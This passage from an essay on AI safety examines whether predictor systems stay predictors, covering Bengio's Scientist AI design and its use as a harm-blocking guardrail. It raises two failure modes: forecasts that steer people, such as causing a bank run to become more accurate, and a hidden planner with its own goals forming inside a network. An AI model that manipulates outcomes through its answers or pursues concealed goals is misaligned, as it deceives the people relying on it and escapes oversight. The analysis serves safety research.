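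Neither argument implies that a predictor trained on fixed data will become an agent on its own. The commercial argument is about what people will build, and the argument about intelligence gives them another reason to build agents. The argument about intelligence applies to training only if training lets the system make those choices and rewards it for the results.

### A system designed to remain a predictor

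Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed to stop at prediction on purpose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI has a world model that proposes theories to explain the available data, and a second component that answers questions by combining them. In its ideal form, the probability it gives to an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{T} P(y \mid x, T)\, P(T \mid D),$$

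where $D$ is the data and each $T$ is a theory. The sum covers what is likely to be true and includes no term for what would be desirable. The design also avoids lasting goals and memory that carries over between questions.

One objection is that a prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose a bank's customers read the system's forecasts. If it forecasts a 5% chance of a run on the bank, they stay calm and a run happens 5% of the time. If it forecasts 99%, they panic and a run happens 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second leaves less uncertainty. On the logarithmic score, a standard measure of error, the first has an average error of about 0.29 bits and the second about 0.08. Training that scored the system on what happened after people read its forecasts would therefore favor the forecast that causes the run.

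Bengio and colleagues reply that training should not depend on the real-world effects of the system's answers. If the system learns only from data that its answers couldn't have influenced, training doesn't reward it for causing a run. Stuart Armstrong had earlier suggested a related safeguard, asking question-answering AIs what would happen if nobody read the answer. This removes the incentive to influence events, but it can make forecasts less useful, because people do read them. The safeguard also has to keep working through repeated retraining, when new data will include events that the system's earlier answers helped to cause.

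Another worry is that training could produce a hidden planner inside the network that computes the answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so more computing power should bring the network closer to it and leave less room for goals of its own. This is a reason to trust a network that reaches that solution, but a real network will fall short of it, and the argument doesn't show what the remaining errors would look like.

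People could also turn the predictor into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying it out. The proposal includes a similar arrangement, in which the Scientist AI would act as a guardrail for a separate agent, estimating the chance that each proposed action causes serious harm and blocking those above a threshold. It could also suggest informative experiments for people to run, which partly answers Gwern's point about collecting data. In these arrangements the predictor still only predicts, but the larger system pursues goals that come from outside the predictor.

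In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the approach. The paper presents a design and reports no trained Scientist AI. A trained one would be evidence that the halfway stage is stable only if it continued to show no signs of planning as it grew and as its developers updated it.

### What developers choose

Most work on language agents uses predictors to build agents. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) teaches a model to predict its environment as an intermediate stage, before training it with rewards for success. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) calls reinforcement learning a dominant way to improve such agents, and trains prediction and action together.

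A system can be given goals without being given planning, however. The agent in the co-training paper has a goal and a better model but no search, so it runs no simulations when it acts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by contrast, reports that after reinforcement learning on prediction, a model's written reasoning often worked through what a command would do before issuing it. Its predictions on one set of computer tasks improved from 69.9% to 78.3% correct, and the paper attributes its success at tasks to these better predictions. Che and colleagues' controls are a reason for caution about that explanation, because comparing a model before and after training can't separate the effect of better prediction from the other effects of training.

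Developers have commercial reasons to make these choices and seldom leave a capable predictor alone, but that doesn't show that it would change without their intervention. Researchers could test this by dividing copies of one trained predictor into three groups. The first would continue training only on prediction, with data their outputs never affect. The second would earn reward on tasks that a simple habit solves almost perfectly, and the third on tasks where planning helps a great deal. If planning appeared only in the third group, the halfway stage would be stable under prediction and under rewards that a simple habit can earn, however quickly developers moved systems out of it for commercial reasons.
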